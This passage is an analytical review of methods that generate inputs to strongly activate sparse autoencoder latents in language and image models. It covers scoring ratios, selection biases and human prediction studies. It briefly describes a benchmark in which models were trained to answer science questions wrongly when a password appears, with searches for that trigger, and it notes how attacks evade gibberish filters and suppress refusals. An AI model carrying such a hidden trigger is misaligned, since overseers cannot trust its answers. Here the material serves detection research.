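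The reference text should also resemble the SAE's training text, with passages of similar length. Otherwise, a generated input may score well only because the reference text lacks the latent's usual subject. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B may be an example, because Neuronpedia searched the Pile for it rather than conversations with users. A latent that responds to polite refusals might have few activations in the Pile, and a short generated refusal could activate it more strongly than any passage there. However, a sample that matches the training text also keeps its coincidences, such as recipes that are always in French. A researcher who wants to know how a latent behaves on unfamiliar text needs a second corpus that differs from the training text.

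## Why are scores hard to compare across layers and kinds of latent?

An activation ratio of 0.8 can be a good result for one latent and a poor one for another, even with the same reference dataset. Some latents are much harder to activate than others, depending on the layer, the SAE and what the latent responds to. An average over many latents therefore depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

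### Layers differ in scale and in difficulty

In Gemma 2 2B, reference maxima tend to rise with depth. Cardoso and colleagues plot the top dataset activations of the first 50 latents in every layer, and the later layers typically have much higher values. The likely cause is Lieberum and colleagues' rescaling, described earlier, which made activations larger in layers with longer vectors. The rescaling also raises the JumpReLU thresholds by the same factor, so we would expect the rise in thresholds that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* plots for this model even if every layer had the same thresholds during training.

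The activation ratio removes this difference in scale from the score, but not from the search. A fluency penalty with the same weights in every layer, such as ADAPT's, still has more influence relative to activation in early layers than in late ones. Dividing the activation by the reference maximum before subtracting the penalty would fix this, but the search would then need the dataset.

The ratio doesn't remove differences in difficulty. Cardoso and colleagues drew their set of difficult latents from the last three of their six layers, because GCG does worst there. The difficulty may come more from GCG than from the layers themselves, since BEAST does slightly better than GCG in the last ones and ADAPT's results are fairly steady across all six. GCG uses a gradient through every layer below the latent to make a linear estimate of the effect of swapping a token, and this estimate is likely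 to be less accurate when there are more layers. Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate on latents from all six layers but don't report its accuracy for each layer, so this explanation is a guess.

### Latents that promote the next word

Some latents are easier to understand from their effect on the model's output than from the text that activates them. Researchers call these "say X" latents, because they raise the probability that the model's next token will be X. For example, a hypothetical latent that promotes "north" might be active at the end of "the compass needle points", "in spring the geese fly" and "Scotland lies to England's". These texts have little in common, and none contains the word "north". The next word in the dataset may not be "north" either, since the passage about geese could continue with "home".

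A score based on the input works badly for such a latent. An optimiser could get a very high activation with "north south north south", because the model would predict "north" next. The ratio would be excellent, but a reader would probably conclude that the latent detects lists of compass directions. A more natural prompt about geese might have a lower ratio and be no clearer. The activation measures how strongly the latent is active, but doesn't identify the word it promotes.

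Cardoso and colleagues dealt with this in their human ratings by showing the model's three most likely next tokens after each prompt, but they don't report how many of their latents are of this kind. The proportion is probably higher near the output. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 Small to avoid layers that specialise in predicting the next token. In the benchmark of four methods, a sixth of the 486 latents come from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, which is the kind of layer Gao and colleagues avoided.

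A better test for these latents is to remove the latent and see how the predictions change. If the probability of "north" after the geese prompt falls from 60% to 10%, the latent promotes "north" there. Gao and colleagues did something similar on a large scale in GPT-2 Small. They removed active latents one at a time and recorded the change in the model's score for every vocabulary token, at that position and later ones. They summarised the changes d₁, d₂, … as

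(Σ |dᵢ|)² / Σ dᵢ²

This measure equals 4 if four scores change by the same amount and the rest stay the same, so it works as a count of affected scores. For a typical latent, the count was 10% to 14% of all scores, compared with about 60% for removing one number from the model's own activation vector. Even 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens, so most latents at that depth don't simply promote one word.

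### Differences between SAEs

The number of latents in an SAE affects what each one responds to. Lieberum and colleagues trained a series of SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, with between 16,384 and 524,288 latents. In the wider SAEs, most latents were active less often. Part of the reason may be feature splitting, in which one latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specialised latents in a wider one. A narrow SAE might have one latent for magnets where a wider SAE has separate ones for fridge magnets, electromagnets and magnetic resonance imaging. A prompt about magnets in general would score well on the first SAE and poorly on the second. Rarer latents also tend to have lower reference maxima, so a high ratio is easier to reach once a search has found the right text. These two effects push scores in opposite directions, and no one seems to have measured which is larger.

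The rule that decides which latents are active matters too. A JumpReLU latent needs only to pass its own threshold, whereas in a TopK SAE it has to be among the k highest. Suppose that a magnet latent has a value of 5 before this rule applies, on two different prompts:

| | Highest values of other latents | Activation with a threshold of 4 | Activation with TopK, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 5 |
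| Prompt B | 9, 7, 6 | 5 | 0 |

With TopK, a search can improve prompt B by removing whatever activates the other latents, without adding anything about magnets. Gao and colleagues note that TopK sets many weak activations to zero. Its histogram therefore leaves out weak activations that the other design's histogram includes, and a prompt's percentile among active tokens is not comparable between the two.

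The older penalty on activations also distorts scores, because it shrinks the activations of SAEs trained with it. For a latent whose direction is perpendicular to the others, the activation z that minimises (v − z)² + λz is v − λ/2, where v is the best value without a penalty, so every activation loses the same amount. If that amount is 10, a prompt at 60 and a reference maximum of 40 become 50 and 30, and their ratio rises from 1.50 to 1.67. A prompt at 36 becomes 26, and its ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The penalty therefore moves ratios further from 1. The directions of real latents overlap, so the effect will be less regular.

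SAEs also differ in which of a layer's activations they reconstruct. Gemma Scope includes SAEs for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, the two components of each layer. Both benchmarks of search methods used only the residual stream. For each location, Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs with different numbers of active latents per token, so "the 16,384-latent SAE at layer 12" could refer to more than one SAE.

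They also found that reconstruction error is close to zero at the start of a text and rises quickly over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it is nearly flat after 100 tokens, while for MLP outputs it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. An SAE therefore behaves differently on a ten-token prompt than in the middle of a 128-token passage, and the size of the difference depends on the SAE's location in the model.

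### Does a score measure the SAE or the model?

If latents in one SAE score higher than latents in another, the cause may be the model the SAE was trained on. Gohil, Sheng and Feng examined this in *ViSAEBench* (ICML 2026) by training 60 SAEs on five image models of the same type and size, using the same ImageNet photographs. They calculated seven measures of quality for each SAE and split the variance of each measure into a part due to the model and a part due to the SAE's settings.

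Suppose two SAE settings score 0.80 and 0.82 on one model and 0.30 and 0.34 on another. The choice of model then accounts for over 99% of the variance. Gohil and colleagues found that the model explained more than 90% of the variance on three of their measures and more than 60% on five. The SAE's settings mattered more than the model only for reconstruction error. The clearest case was a Masked Autoencoder, an image model that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. None of the SAEs trained on it had latents with more spatial structure than chance would produce, while the SAEs for the other four models had plenty. A researcher who had tested only the Masked Autoencoder might have attributed the lack of structure to the SAE rather than the model.

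These percentages depend on which models and SAEs the study included. A study of five very different models with similar SAEs will always attribute a large share to the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that sparsity and a large number of latents most influence whether a latent has a single meaning. The two findings are compatible if SAE settings matter a lot within one model but less than the differences between models. Neither study scored generated images against dataset maxima, so applying their results to activation ratios is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

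Training noise also makes scores hard to compare for language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. One experiment compares four variants of an SAE, each trained with three random seeds and measured at nine points during training. On 15 of the 34 measures, the choice of variant accounted for less than 10% of the variance, and the rest came from the seeds and the point in training. The four variants were similar, so small differences between them are expected. Still, anyone claiming that one SAE's latents are easier to visualise than another's should use the same model, layer and corpus, and train each SAE several times.

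### Measuring density, locality and diversity

Even within a single SAE, latents vary a great deal. *ContextBench* classifies them by density, by how many different tokens activate them (diversity) and by how concentrated their activation is within a passage (locality). Its team did this by hand. Cardoso and colleagues turned the same ideas into formulas, using statistics and top examples from Neuronpedia:

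density = active tokens / all tokens

locality = (1/N) Σⱼ (maxᵢ aᵢⱼ / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ)

diversity = (number of different peak tokens, ignoring capitals) / N

N is the number of top examples, and aᵢⱼ is the activation on token i of example j. The peak token is the one with the highest activation in its example. (The printed formula for locality mistakenly sums over the tokens on the outside as well, when it should average over the examples.)

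One latent might fire almost only on "perhaps", and another on any French text. In a million tokens of mostly English text, "perhaps" might occur 200 times. If 1% of the tokens are French and the second latent is active on 90% of them, it has 9,000 active tokens. In a typical top example, the first latent has an activation of 8 on "perhaps" and 0.4 on the next token, so its locality (peak activation divided by summed activation) is 8/8.4, or about 0.95. The second is active on 100 tokens of a French passage, with an average of 5 and a peak of 9, so its locality is 9/500, or about 0.02. If each latent has ten top examples, the second's peaks might fall on eight different words, such as "dans" and "cette".

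| | "Perhaps" latent | French latent |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Locality | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Diversity | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The formulas separate these two latents well, but they have some odd properties. If a passage contains "perhaps" twice, with activations of 8 and 7, the locality for that passage falls to 0.53, although the latent still responds to only one word. If Neuronpedia's passages had ten tokens instead of 128, the French latent's locality would be roughly ten times as high. The lowest possible diversity is 1/N, where N is the number of examples. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and ignoring capitals doesn't merge them.

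Locality and diversity also use only the top examples. A latent whose ten strongest examples all peak on "perhaps" has a diversity of 0.1, even if it also responds, more weakly, to "maybe", "possibly" and "I suppose". A latent that promotes "north" would have high diversity because its peaks fall on many different words, although its effect on the output is narrow.

"Low" and "high" density are also relative. *ContextBench* counts a density below 0.1% as low for its Gemma SAE, but anything above 0.061% as high for its Llama SAE, which has eight times as many latents. A latent active on 0.08% of tokens would therefore be low-density in the Gemma SAE and high-density in the Llama SAE. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026), a study of image models, counts a latent as dense if it is active on more than 0.1% of images. An image contains many patches, so it isn't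 the same unit as a token.

### One word in a large vocabulary

Cardoso and colleagues compare finding a prompt for a rare single-token latent to looking for a needle in a haystack. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and the "perhaps" latent may be inactive on nearly all of them. A prompt with the wrong word therefore gives the search little information about which word would activate the latent.

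We can estimate how hard this is for GCG. In the benchmark of four methods, it tested 9,600 candidates per latent, each with one of ten tokens replaced. Only replacements at the last position count here, because that is where the benchmark measures the activation, so about 960 candidates matter. If GCG chose replacements at random from the whole vocabulary, it would have a 0.4% chance of trying "perhaps" there. The gradient helps by narrowing the choice to a shortlist of 512 tokens, but GCG still picks from the shortlist at random. Even if "perhaps" were on the shortlist at every step, the chance of never picking it would be

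(1 − 1/512)⁹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.15

For just one of the six prompts, which gets 160 relevant candidates, the chance of missing "perhaps" is 73%. A shorter list would help with this latent if the gradient put "perhaps" on it.

The French latent is much easier. If 5,000 tokens in the vocabulary are recognisably French, 960 random replacements would include about 19 of them. Each French word is likely to raise the activation a little, and French words at other positions help too, so the search can improve the prompt one step at a time.

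Another experiment in *ContextBench* shows how badly searches do without such intermediate steps. *ContextBench* trained versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared, then searched for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. EPO found the single-token password "flower" in 5.1% of cases, and GCG found it in 2.5%. Neither method found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", probably because part of a password has no effect. These searches targeted the model's answer instead of a latent, so the percentages don't carry over to latents, but the difficulty is the same.

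A simple alternative for single-token latents is to run each token in the vocabulary through the model as its own prompt. This would take about 256,000 tokens, roughly as many as ADAPT processes in one run, and the results could be reused for every latent in every layer. Neither benchmark reports such a scan. It would fail for latents that need a particular context, such as "perhaps" at the start of a question, but it would show which latents need a more sophisticated search.

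For single-token latents, the ratio will also often be close to either 0 or 1, because better context may add little once a search has found the token, such as "perhaps". A method that succeeds on six of ten such latents has a mean ratio of about 0.6. It could get the same mean by reaching 0.6 on each of ten broad latents, so equal means can hide quite different results. Broad latents also leave more room for ratios above 1, because an optimiser can pack a prompt with more French or emotional words than an ordinary writer would use.

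This may explain why results in *ContextBench* vary by type of latent. Of the three latent properties, diversity had the largest effect, and EPO's scores relative to the dataset rose steadily from low to high diversity. All methods did much better on latents that respond to a phrase or region of text than on those that respond to a single token. Density had a weaker effect, and scores were highest in the middle category.

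However, the properties overlap, so the effects of diversity and locality are hard to separate. By the benchmark's counts, 50 of its 81 low-diversity latents are also local, compared with 12 of its 57 high-diversity ones. The benchmark also lists the best method for each of the 27 combinations of the three properties, but 13 of these combinations contain only two tested latents each. The dataset examples have the highest average in only one combination, which is one of those 13, and that average includes the suspicious example with a score of 35.4.

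### Latents that are always active or never active

A latent that is active on nearly every token can have a high ratio for any text at all. If its activation is usually around 90 and its reference maximum is 100, a prompt of random words would have a ratio of 0.9. A fairer score for such a latent would subtract the typical activation m from both numbers:

(a − m) / (a₁ − m)

where a is the prompt's activation and a₁ the reference maximum. A prompt at 92 then scores 0.2 instead of 0.92. For a sparse latent, m is zero and the formula gives the ordinary ratio. Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of extremely frequent latents in all the SAEs of their Gemma 2 9B series, so widening the SAE doesn't get rid of them.

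If a latent is dead, meaning it is never active in the reference dataset, its reference maximum is zero and the ratio is undefined. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no steps to prevent it. In their largest SAE the share was only 7%, but that is still more than a million latents. A generated input might show that a supposedly dead latent responds to something the dataset lacks, but an average of ratios can't include that result.

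Researchers usually exclude latents that are active very rarely or very often. *ContextBench* excludes those active on fewer than 0.001% or more than 2% of tokens. This makes the averages easier to interpret, but they then apply only to the remaining latents.

### Equal numbers of each kind

A random sample of latents may contain very few of the rarer kinds. Cardoso and colleagues therefore used stratified sampling, which divides a population into groups and draws from each one separately. They took the first 1,000 latents in each layer and divided them into thirds by density, by locality and by diversity, which gave 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groups. They drew the same number of latents from each group, apparently three per layer. This is a sensible way to test whether a method fails on a particular kind of latent.

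The resulting win rates don't describe the whole SAE, as noted earlier, and the gap can be large. Say that 800 of the 1,000 latents are of common kinds, on which a method wins 90% of the time, and 200 are of rare kinds, on which it wins 50%. With equal numbers of each, its win rate is 70%. Weighting by the real proportions gives

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

Cardoso and colleagues could correct their averages this way, since they classified all 1,000 latents. But each group has only 18 latents across the six layers, so a win rate of 70% in one group has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If a few large groups made up most of the weighted average, much of that uncertainty would remain.

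The grid also uses percentiles, apparently calculated separately for each layer. "High density" would then mean the top third of that layer's latents, and the top third in layer 3 may be much denser than the top third in layer 25. A difference in scores between the two layers could therefore come from a difference in density, even if both samples are labelled "high density".

Taking the first 1,000 of 16,384 latents is probably harmless in Gemma Scope, because the SAEs start from random weights and nothing in the training gives the order any meaning. But Gemma Scope 2, a later release for the Gemma 3 models, uses Matryoshka SAEs, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). During training, the first few latents of a Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka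 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this is meant to put broad features first and more specific ones later. The first 1,000 latents would therefore probably include too many broad ones, such as those that respond to French, and too few specific ones, such as those that respond to "perhaps". Drawing latents at random from the whole SAE would avoid this bias when repeating the benchmark on Gemma 3.

### Hardness, as GCG finds it

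Cardoso and colleagues built their set of difficult latents using a hardness score H, which is the reference maximum divided by GCG's average activation. The printed formula has a sign error. Once corrected, it replaces negative activations with zero before averaging, which would have no effect if the activations had already passed through a JumpReLU. The search may therefore have recorded activations from an earlier stage of the encoder. If so, the average includes values below the latent's threshold, which makes some latents look easier than they are.

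The score H measures how quickly and reliably GCG succeeds, so a latent can look difficult even when GCG succeeds on it. If one prompt reaches the reference maximum immediately and the other five stay at zero, the average is a sixth of the maximum and H is 6. The main benchmark takes the best of the six prompts, so it gives the same latent a ratio of 1. H also rises with the reference maximum, so a single strange passage in the dataset can make a latent look difficult.

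The 50 latents in the weighted set come from five groups ordered by hardness, with 5 from the easiest group, then 8, 10, 12 and 15. The resulting bias against GCG can be substantial. Suppose that GCG succeeds on 100%, 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% of the latents in the five groups, for an average of 62%. Another method also succeeds on 62% overall, but its failures have nothing to do with GCG's, so its rate is 62% in every group. On the weighted set, GCG's expected success rate is

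(5 × 100% + 8 × 90% + 10 × 70% + 12 × 40% + 15 × 10%) / 50 = 51%

The other method stays at 62%. It appears to be better by 11 percentage points, although the two are equally good on the full set. The gap would be smaller if both methods failed on the same latents.

Luck adds to the bias if researchers reuse the same runs they calculated hardness from. Some latents are in the hardest group only because of an unlucky GCG run, and a new run would probably do better on them. Running GCG again removes this part of the bias, but not the part that comes from latents on which GCG consistently does poorly.

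Comparisons between versions of GCG, such as runs with different fluency weights, are much less affected, because the selection doesn't favour a competitor. For comparisons with other methods, researchers could average hardness over all the methods tested. They could also define hardness without using any of them, for instance by scanning the vocabulary for the best one-word prompt and measuring how far it falls below the reference maximum.

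## Do strongly activating inputs show people what a latent responds to?

Prompts with high activations often show what a latent responds to, but the evidence for text comes mainly from people who already knew what it responds to. Cardoso and colleagues found that such prompts got better ratings from people who had first read a description of the latent. In experiments with image models, generated images helped people who had no description, but ordinary photographs helped more in one experiment.

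### Ratings by people who knew the answer

Cardoso and colleagues had three people, one of them an author of the paper, rate prompts for 60 latents. Fifty came from the set weighted towards latents that GCG finds hard. The team added ten with an activation ratio above 1 to check whether very strong prompts are readable. For each latent, the raters saw three prompts in random order: one from plain GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty, and one from ADAPT.

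The raters also saw a description of the latent and its top dataset examples, with highlighting to show how strongly each token activated it, and they could look the latent up on Neuronpedia. The paper's authors wrote the descriptions themselves because some latents are hard to work out even from dataset examples. The rating scale has five grades, shown here with invented prompts for a magnet latent:

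| Rating | Meaning | Possible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No discernible pattern | "Tuesday )] ofrec lampshade vel" |
| 2 | Right general subject, otherwise uninterpretable | "physics ][ voltage lab ohm" |
| 3 | Understandable in context, but not from the prompt alone | "fridge door poles stick steel" |
| 4 | Clear pattern that differs from the dataset examples, for instance in language | "der Magnet zieht Eisen an" |
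| 5 | Obvious pattern that closely matches the dataset examples | "the magnet attracted iron filings" |

The ratings probably overstate how much a new reader would learn from the prompts. The raters were judging whether a prompt matched a meaning they already knew, which is easier than discovering the meaning. For example, "fridge door poles stick steel" makes sense to someone who has just read "text about magnets", but might otherwise suggest kitchens. Grade 3 is meant to allow for this by having raters imagine what they would have made of the prompt on its own, but it is hard to ignore an answer once you know it.

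The difference between scores of 4 and 5 has little to do with readability. The German prompt scores lower than the English one, even though it is clear and shows that the latent responds to magnets in more than one language, which English dataset examples could not show.

To measure how well the raters agreed, Cardoso and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

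Their result was 0.650, so the raters disagreed about a third as much as they would have if someone had shuffled their ratings. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. Averaging three ratings removes some of the noise. If the raters' errors were independent, the reliability of the average would be about

(3 × 0.65) / (1 + 2 × 0.65) ≈ 0.85

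But all three raters read the same description, and if it was wrong, it could have misled them all in the same way.

### Do stronger prompts get better ratings?

For plain GCG, the correlation between activation and rating across 60 latents was 0.645, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.77. Differences in activation therefore account for about 42% of the variation in ratings (0.645 squared). Cardoso and colleagues report that prompts with a ratio above 1 were overwhelmingly interpretable, while the relationship was less clear at lower activations. They call the results direct evidence that optimising for activation finds meaningful patterns rather than artefacts.

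The choice of latents probably raised the correlation. Suppose the ratios of the 50 difficult latents had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and their correlation with the ratings was 0.50. Adding ten latents with a ratio of 1.2 would widen the range of ratios and so raise the correlation to 0.59, even if ratio and rating were related in the same way for all 60 latents.

The correlation also reflects differences between latents, so it could be strong even if raising a given latent's activation did not make its prompts easier to interpret. Some latents may be easier both to activate and to interpret. For example, if a latent responds only to "perhaps", a successful prompt has a high activation and contains "perhaps", so readers can easily interpret it. GCG may only find prompts with low activations for a latent that responds to a subtle feature of a document's structure, and even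 a strongly activating prompt may puzzle readers.

Comparing prompts for the same latent avoids this problem, and here the results favour stronger prompts. ADAPT generally reaches higher activations than GCG, and its prompts also got better ratings. Cardoso and colleagues report a Wilcoxon statistic of 4,459.5 and p < 10⁻⁸. However, with one pair of ratings per latent, the statistic could not exceed

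60 × 61 / 2 = 1,830

The test must therefore have used several pairs per latent, most likely one for each rater. Three ratings of the same prompt are not independent, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. ADAPT's advantage may well be real, but it would probably be smaller on latents that were not chosen for being hard for GCG.

### Does natural text help?

Developers of these methods disagree about whether inputs should read like ordinary language. *ContextBench* proposes that fluent inputs are "more revealing of underlying mechanisms" and more likely to represent patterns that generalise. It also argues that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in real use, which matters for safety testing even if they are no easier to interpret.

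Thompson and colleagues built EPO to avoid gibberish. It returns prompts for penalty weights from 0.1 to 10, because the right amount of fluency depends partly on what the reader wants. They also thought the prompts were easier to understand when they measured cross-entropy with a larger language model, but they did not test this with readers.

Cardoso and colleagues tested two separate claims in favour of a fluency penalty. The first is that it keeps the search away from dead ends. As described earlier, activation fell as the penalty's weight rose from 0.3 to 9, which counts against this claim. The second is that it makes prompts easier to interpret. With a weight of 1, the ratings were about the same as without a penalty, though slightly less spread out.

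They also argue that fluency matters less here than in attacks on language models. An attacker needs natural text to get past filters that block gibberish. An attack can also succeed in several ways, such as by suppressing a refusal or diverting the model's attention, whereas a search that targets a latent specifies exactly what has to activate. Specifying the target is a good reason to trust that the prompt activated the right latent, but a person may still be unable to see why it did.

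The ratings are weak evidence against fluency, because the fluency penalty may have been too small to matter. Most of the rated latents come from the last three of the benchmark's six layers, where activations tend to be large. If a garbled prompt has an activation of 60 and a cross-entropy of 10, then with a penalty weight of 1, a natural prompt with a cross-entropy of 5 would need an activation above 55 to replace it. The search would then behave much like plain GCG, so similar ratings would not be surprising.

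The study could also have missed a small effect. If the difference between a latent's two ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the average difference would be about a quarter of a point. ADAPT also used a fluency penalty and got the best ratings, but its prompts tended to have higher activations, so we can't tell whether the penalty improved its ratings.

A direct test would be to show readers a fluent prompt and a garbled one that activate the same latent about equally. Neither side has reported such a test. EPO could supply many of the prompts, since it returns a range from fluent to garbled. However, prompts with matching activations might have to come from separate runs.

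### Fluent text can still be hard to interpret

*ContextBench* uses human ratings to measure fluency. Five annotators rated 80 sentences, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 (completely unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural). Ordering the sentences by average rating gave nearly the same result as ordering them by negative cross-entropy (rank correlation 0.94), so text that a language model predicts well also tends to seem natural to people.

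The sentences came from a different part of the benchmark, in which a method edits one sentence of a story to change the word that the model predicts later. The annotators didn't judge what any latent responds to, so the correlation of 0.94 supports cross-entropy as a measure of fluency but not as a measure of how much a prompt reveals about a latent. Some of the correlation may also come from the mixture of methods. GPT-4o writes far more naturally than EPO, so a measure that only separated their sentences would correlate fairly well with the annotators' judgements.

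*ContextBench* acknowledges that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and repeated words, and that it depends on the language model used to measure it. A prompt such as "magnet magnet magnet magnet" can have a very low cross-entropy without being natural, but it would give a reader a good idea of what a magnet latent responds to.

Thompson and colleagues' prompts show how far fluency and interpretability can come apart. One neuron in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and "eg", and even to the misspelling "exmaple". Two of its prompts were:

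| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 7.7 | 10.1 |

A reader who saw only the first prompt, which is fluent, might guess that the neuron responds to radio frequencies or programming. The second prompt is garbled, but it helps because the two prompts share little except "so for example". Natural text can thus suggest plausible but wrong interpretations. It can also give little idea of what a neuron responds to, as with the fairly fluent prompt from earlier, "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap".

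Showing which words matter may help readers more than making the whole prompt fluent. Thompson and colleagues try 32 replacements for each token and record how far the activation falls. If even the best replacement lowers it sharply, the exact token matters. In the two prompts above, this test would probably mark "example" but not "frequency" or "Longlowball".

### Predicting what an image model responds to

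Researchers who work on image models have tested interpretability more directly, by asking people to predict how a unit will respond. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this with the image classifier Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for one of its feature maps, a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in a picture, and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were photographs in some trials and images generated by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in others. All ten participants did both kinds of trial, as well as some without references, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

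Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with generated reference images and 92% with photographs, and did little better than chance without references. With photographs they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they were right. In a further experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants. When people saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for a generated image and 73% for a photograph, so people learn much less from a single visualisation than from a set.

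The task was deliberately easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of activation. The reference photographs may also have had an unfair advantage, since they looked more like the photographs people had to choose between. A participant could have matched them on overall appearance without working out which part of the picture mattered.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested a harder version of this matching task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy in which the covering changed the unit's activation less. Across more than 12,000 trials, the participants were 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers, who served as experts. Generated images helped about as much as dataset samples, and neither helped much.

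If people either know the answer or guess between the two options, an accuracy of p means that they know it on a share 2p − 1 of trials. This puts the results on a scale where pure guessing scores zero:

| Task and reference images | Accuracy | Share of trials on which people know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, generated references | 82% | 64% |
| Two photographs, photographs as references | 92% | 84% |
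| Two photographs, one generated reference | 65% | 30% |
| Two photographs, one photograph as reference | 73% | 46% |
| Covered photograph, no references | 60% | 20% |
| Covered photograph, generated references | 67% | 34% |

In the covering task, people do better than chance even without reference images, perhaps because they guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the background. Generated images raise the share of answers they know by only 14 percentage points.

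*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used a similar task to compare its own generated images with those from the 2017 method. It randomly assigned 191 people to see one of three kinds of generated image or no images. This design can show which visualisation method works best, but not whether any of them works better than photographs.

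Units in newer image models don't seem to be any easier for people to predict. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports prediction experiments on a range of models and found no benefit from larger models, larger datasets, or different architectures and training methods. The experiments tested individual units, on the assumption that each one represents a feature. If features are spread across many units, as superposition implies, SAE latents might be easier to predict.

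### Prediction tests on SAE latents

Gu and colleagues ran a prediction test on latents of image models, but with a language model as the judge: GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that can read images. They gave it some evidence about a latent and asked which of two unseen photographs activated the latent more. The photographs in each pair looked similar overall but had very different activations, so matching on general appearance was less useful. They tested 1,000 latents, with five pairs each, for every combination of four datasets and two image models.

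Their generated images are edited photographs rather than images built from noise. For each patch where the latent is strongly active, they change the activation vector h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

where z is the latent's activation, w is its decoder direction, and γ sets the size of the edit. A γ of 0 removes the latent's contribution and a γ of 2 doubles it. Another network then turns the changed vectors back into a picture. For one latent, the top photographs suggested pale tail feathers, but the bird's pose or the fact that it was flying could also have explained them. Increasing the latent's activation turned the tail white.

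| Evidence given to the judge | Average accuracy | Range across the eight combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | 63.6% | 59.0–74.1% |
| Top photographs | 66.8% | 61.0–74.7% |
| Top photographs and edited images | 67.5% | 63.8–72.3% |
| Top photographs and photographs with low activations | 71.7% | 67.9–76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 72.7% | 69.2–76.2% |

Adding photographs with low activations to the top photographs raised accuracy by about five percentage points, while adding edited images raised it by less than one. When the judge already had both kinds of photograph, edited images added one point on average and improved the results in seven of the eight combinations. The gains from edited images may be small partly because the edits are unreliable. They moved the latent's activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

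None of these conditions used generated images alone, so the experiment can't show how much a person or a model would learn from just those images. The closest result for text comes from the De Schamphelaere and colleagues study described earlier, where descriptions based on generated texts matched far fewer of the activating passages than descriptions based on corpus examples. But that result also depends on how well a model writes and applies the descriptions.

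### A stronger test for text

A better test of generated prompts would give participants only the prompts and ask them to predict activations on new text. For each latent, a participant might read five generated prompts and choose which of two new passages activates the latent more. Other participants would read five dataset examples, five unrelated texts or nothing. No one would see a description of the latent. No one would judge the same latent twice, because dataset examples could help them interpret the generated prompts.

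The choice of passages would matter as much as the choice of prompts. If one passage is about magnets and the other is a recipe, a vague idea of the latent is enough to choose between them. A harder pair might replace the recipe with a passage about electric motors. Some pairs should include moderately activating passages, because a reader may recognise the most extreme cases without understanding the latent's ordinary behaviour. For latents that promote a particular next word, readers would also need to see the model's predictions, as Cardoso and colleagues' raters did.

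The experiment would not have to be very large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 80% accuracy, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,100 independent judgements per condition, or 11 on each of 100 latents. In practice it would take somewhat more, because judgements about the same latent tend to agree. Cardoso and colleagues published their annotation file with the paper, so a smaller version could start with their 60 latents and new readers who haven't seen the descriptions.

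A language model could make the same predictions much more cheaply than people, but its accuracy wouldn't show how well people can read the prompts. Language models are trained on huge amounts of code, word fragments and text in many scripts, so they may detect patterns in a garbled prompt that most people would miss. Testing people and a model on the same latents would show whether the model's accuracy is a good guide to what people understand.

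## Can an input beat every dataset example and still mislead?

An activation ratio above 1 means that a search found an input that activates the latent more strongly than anything in the reference dataset. Such an input can still mislead, because it lies outside the range where anyone has observed the latent's ordinary role. Interpreting the latent from it requires extrapolation, and the ratio doesn't show whether that extrapolation is safe.

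### Outside the observed range

An encoder measures the activation vector along one direction and ignores the rest. Take the toy magnet latent again, with encoder weights (2, −1), a constant of −1, and a reference maximum of 3.5 on the word "magnet". Suppose a search finds a string of word fragments whose activation vector is (0.5, −6). The latent's activation on it is

2 × 0.5 + 6 − 1 = 6

The ratio is 1.71, but nearly all of the activation comes from the second number in the vector, which was always between 0.5 and 0.9 on the four words of the original sentence. The string has a higher activation than "magnet" for a reason that never occurred in the ordinary text.

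In this case, the SAE's reconstruction error would reveal the problem. On "magnet", the rebuilt vector is 0.07 away from the original. On the string, if no other latent is active, the SAE rebuilds (4.2, 0.2), which is 7.2 away from an original vector of length 6.0. A large reconstruction error on a generated input is an easily computed sign that the SAE is working outside its normal range, though a small error doesn't prove that the input is typical.

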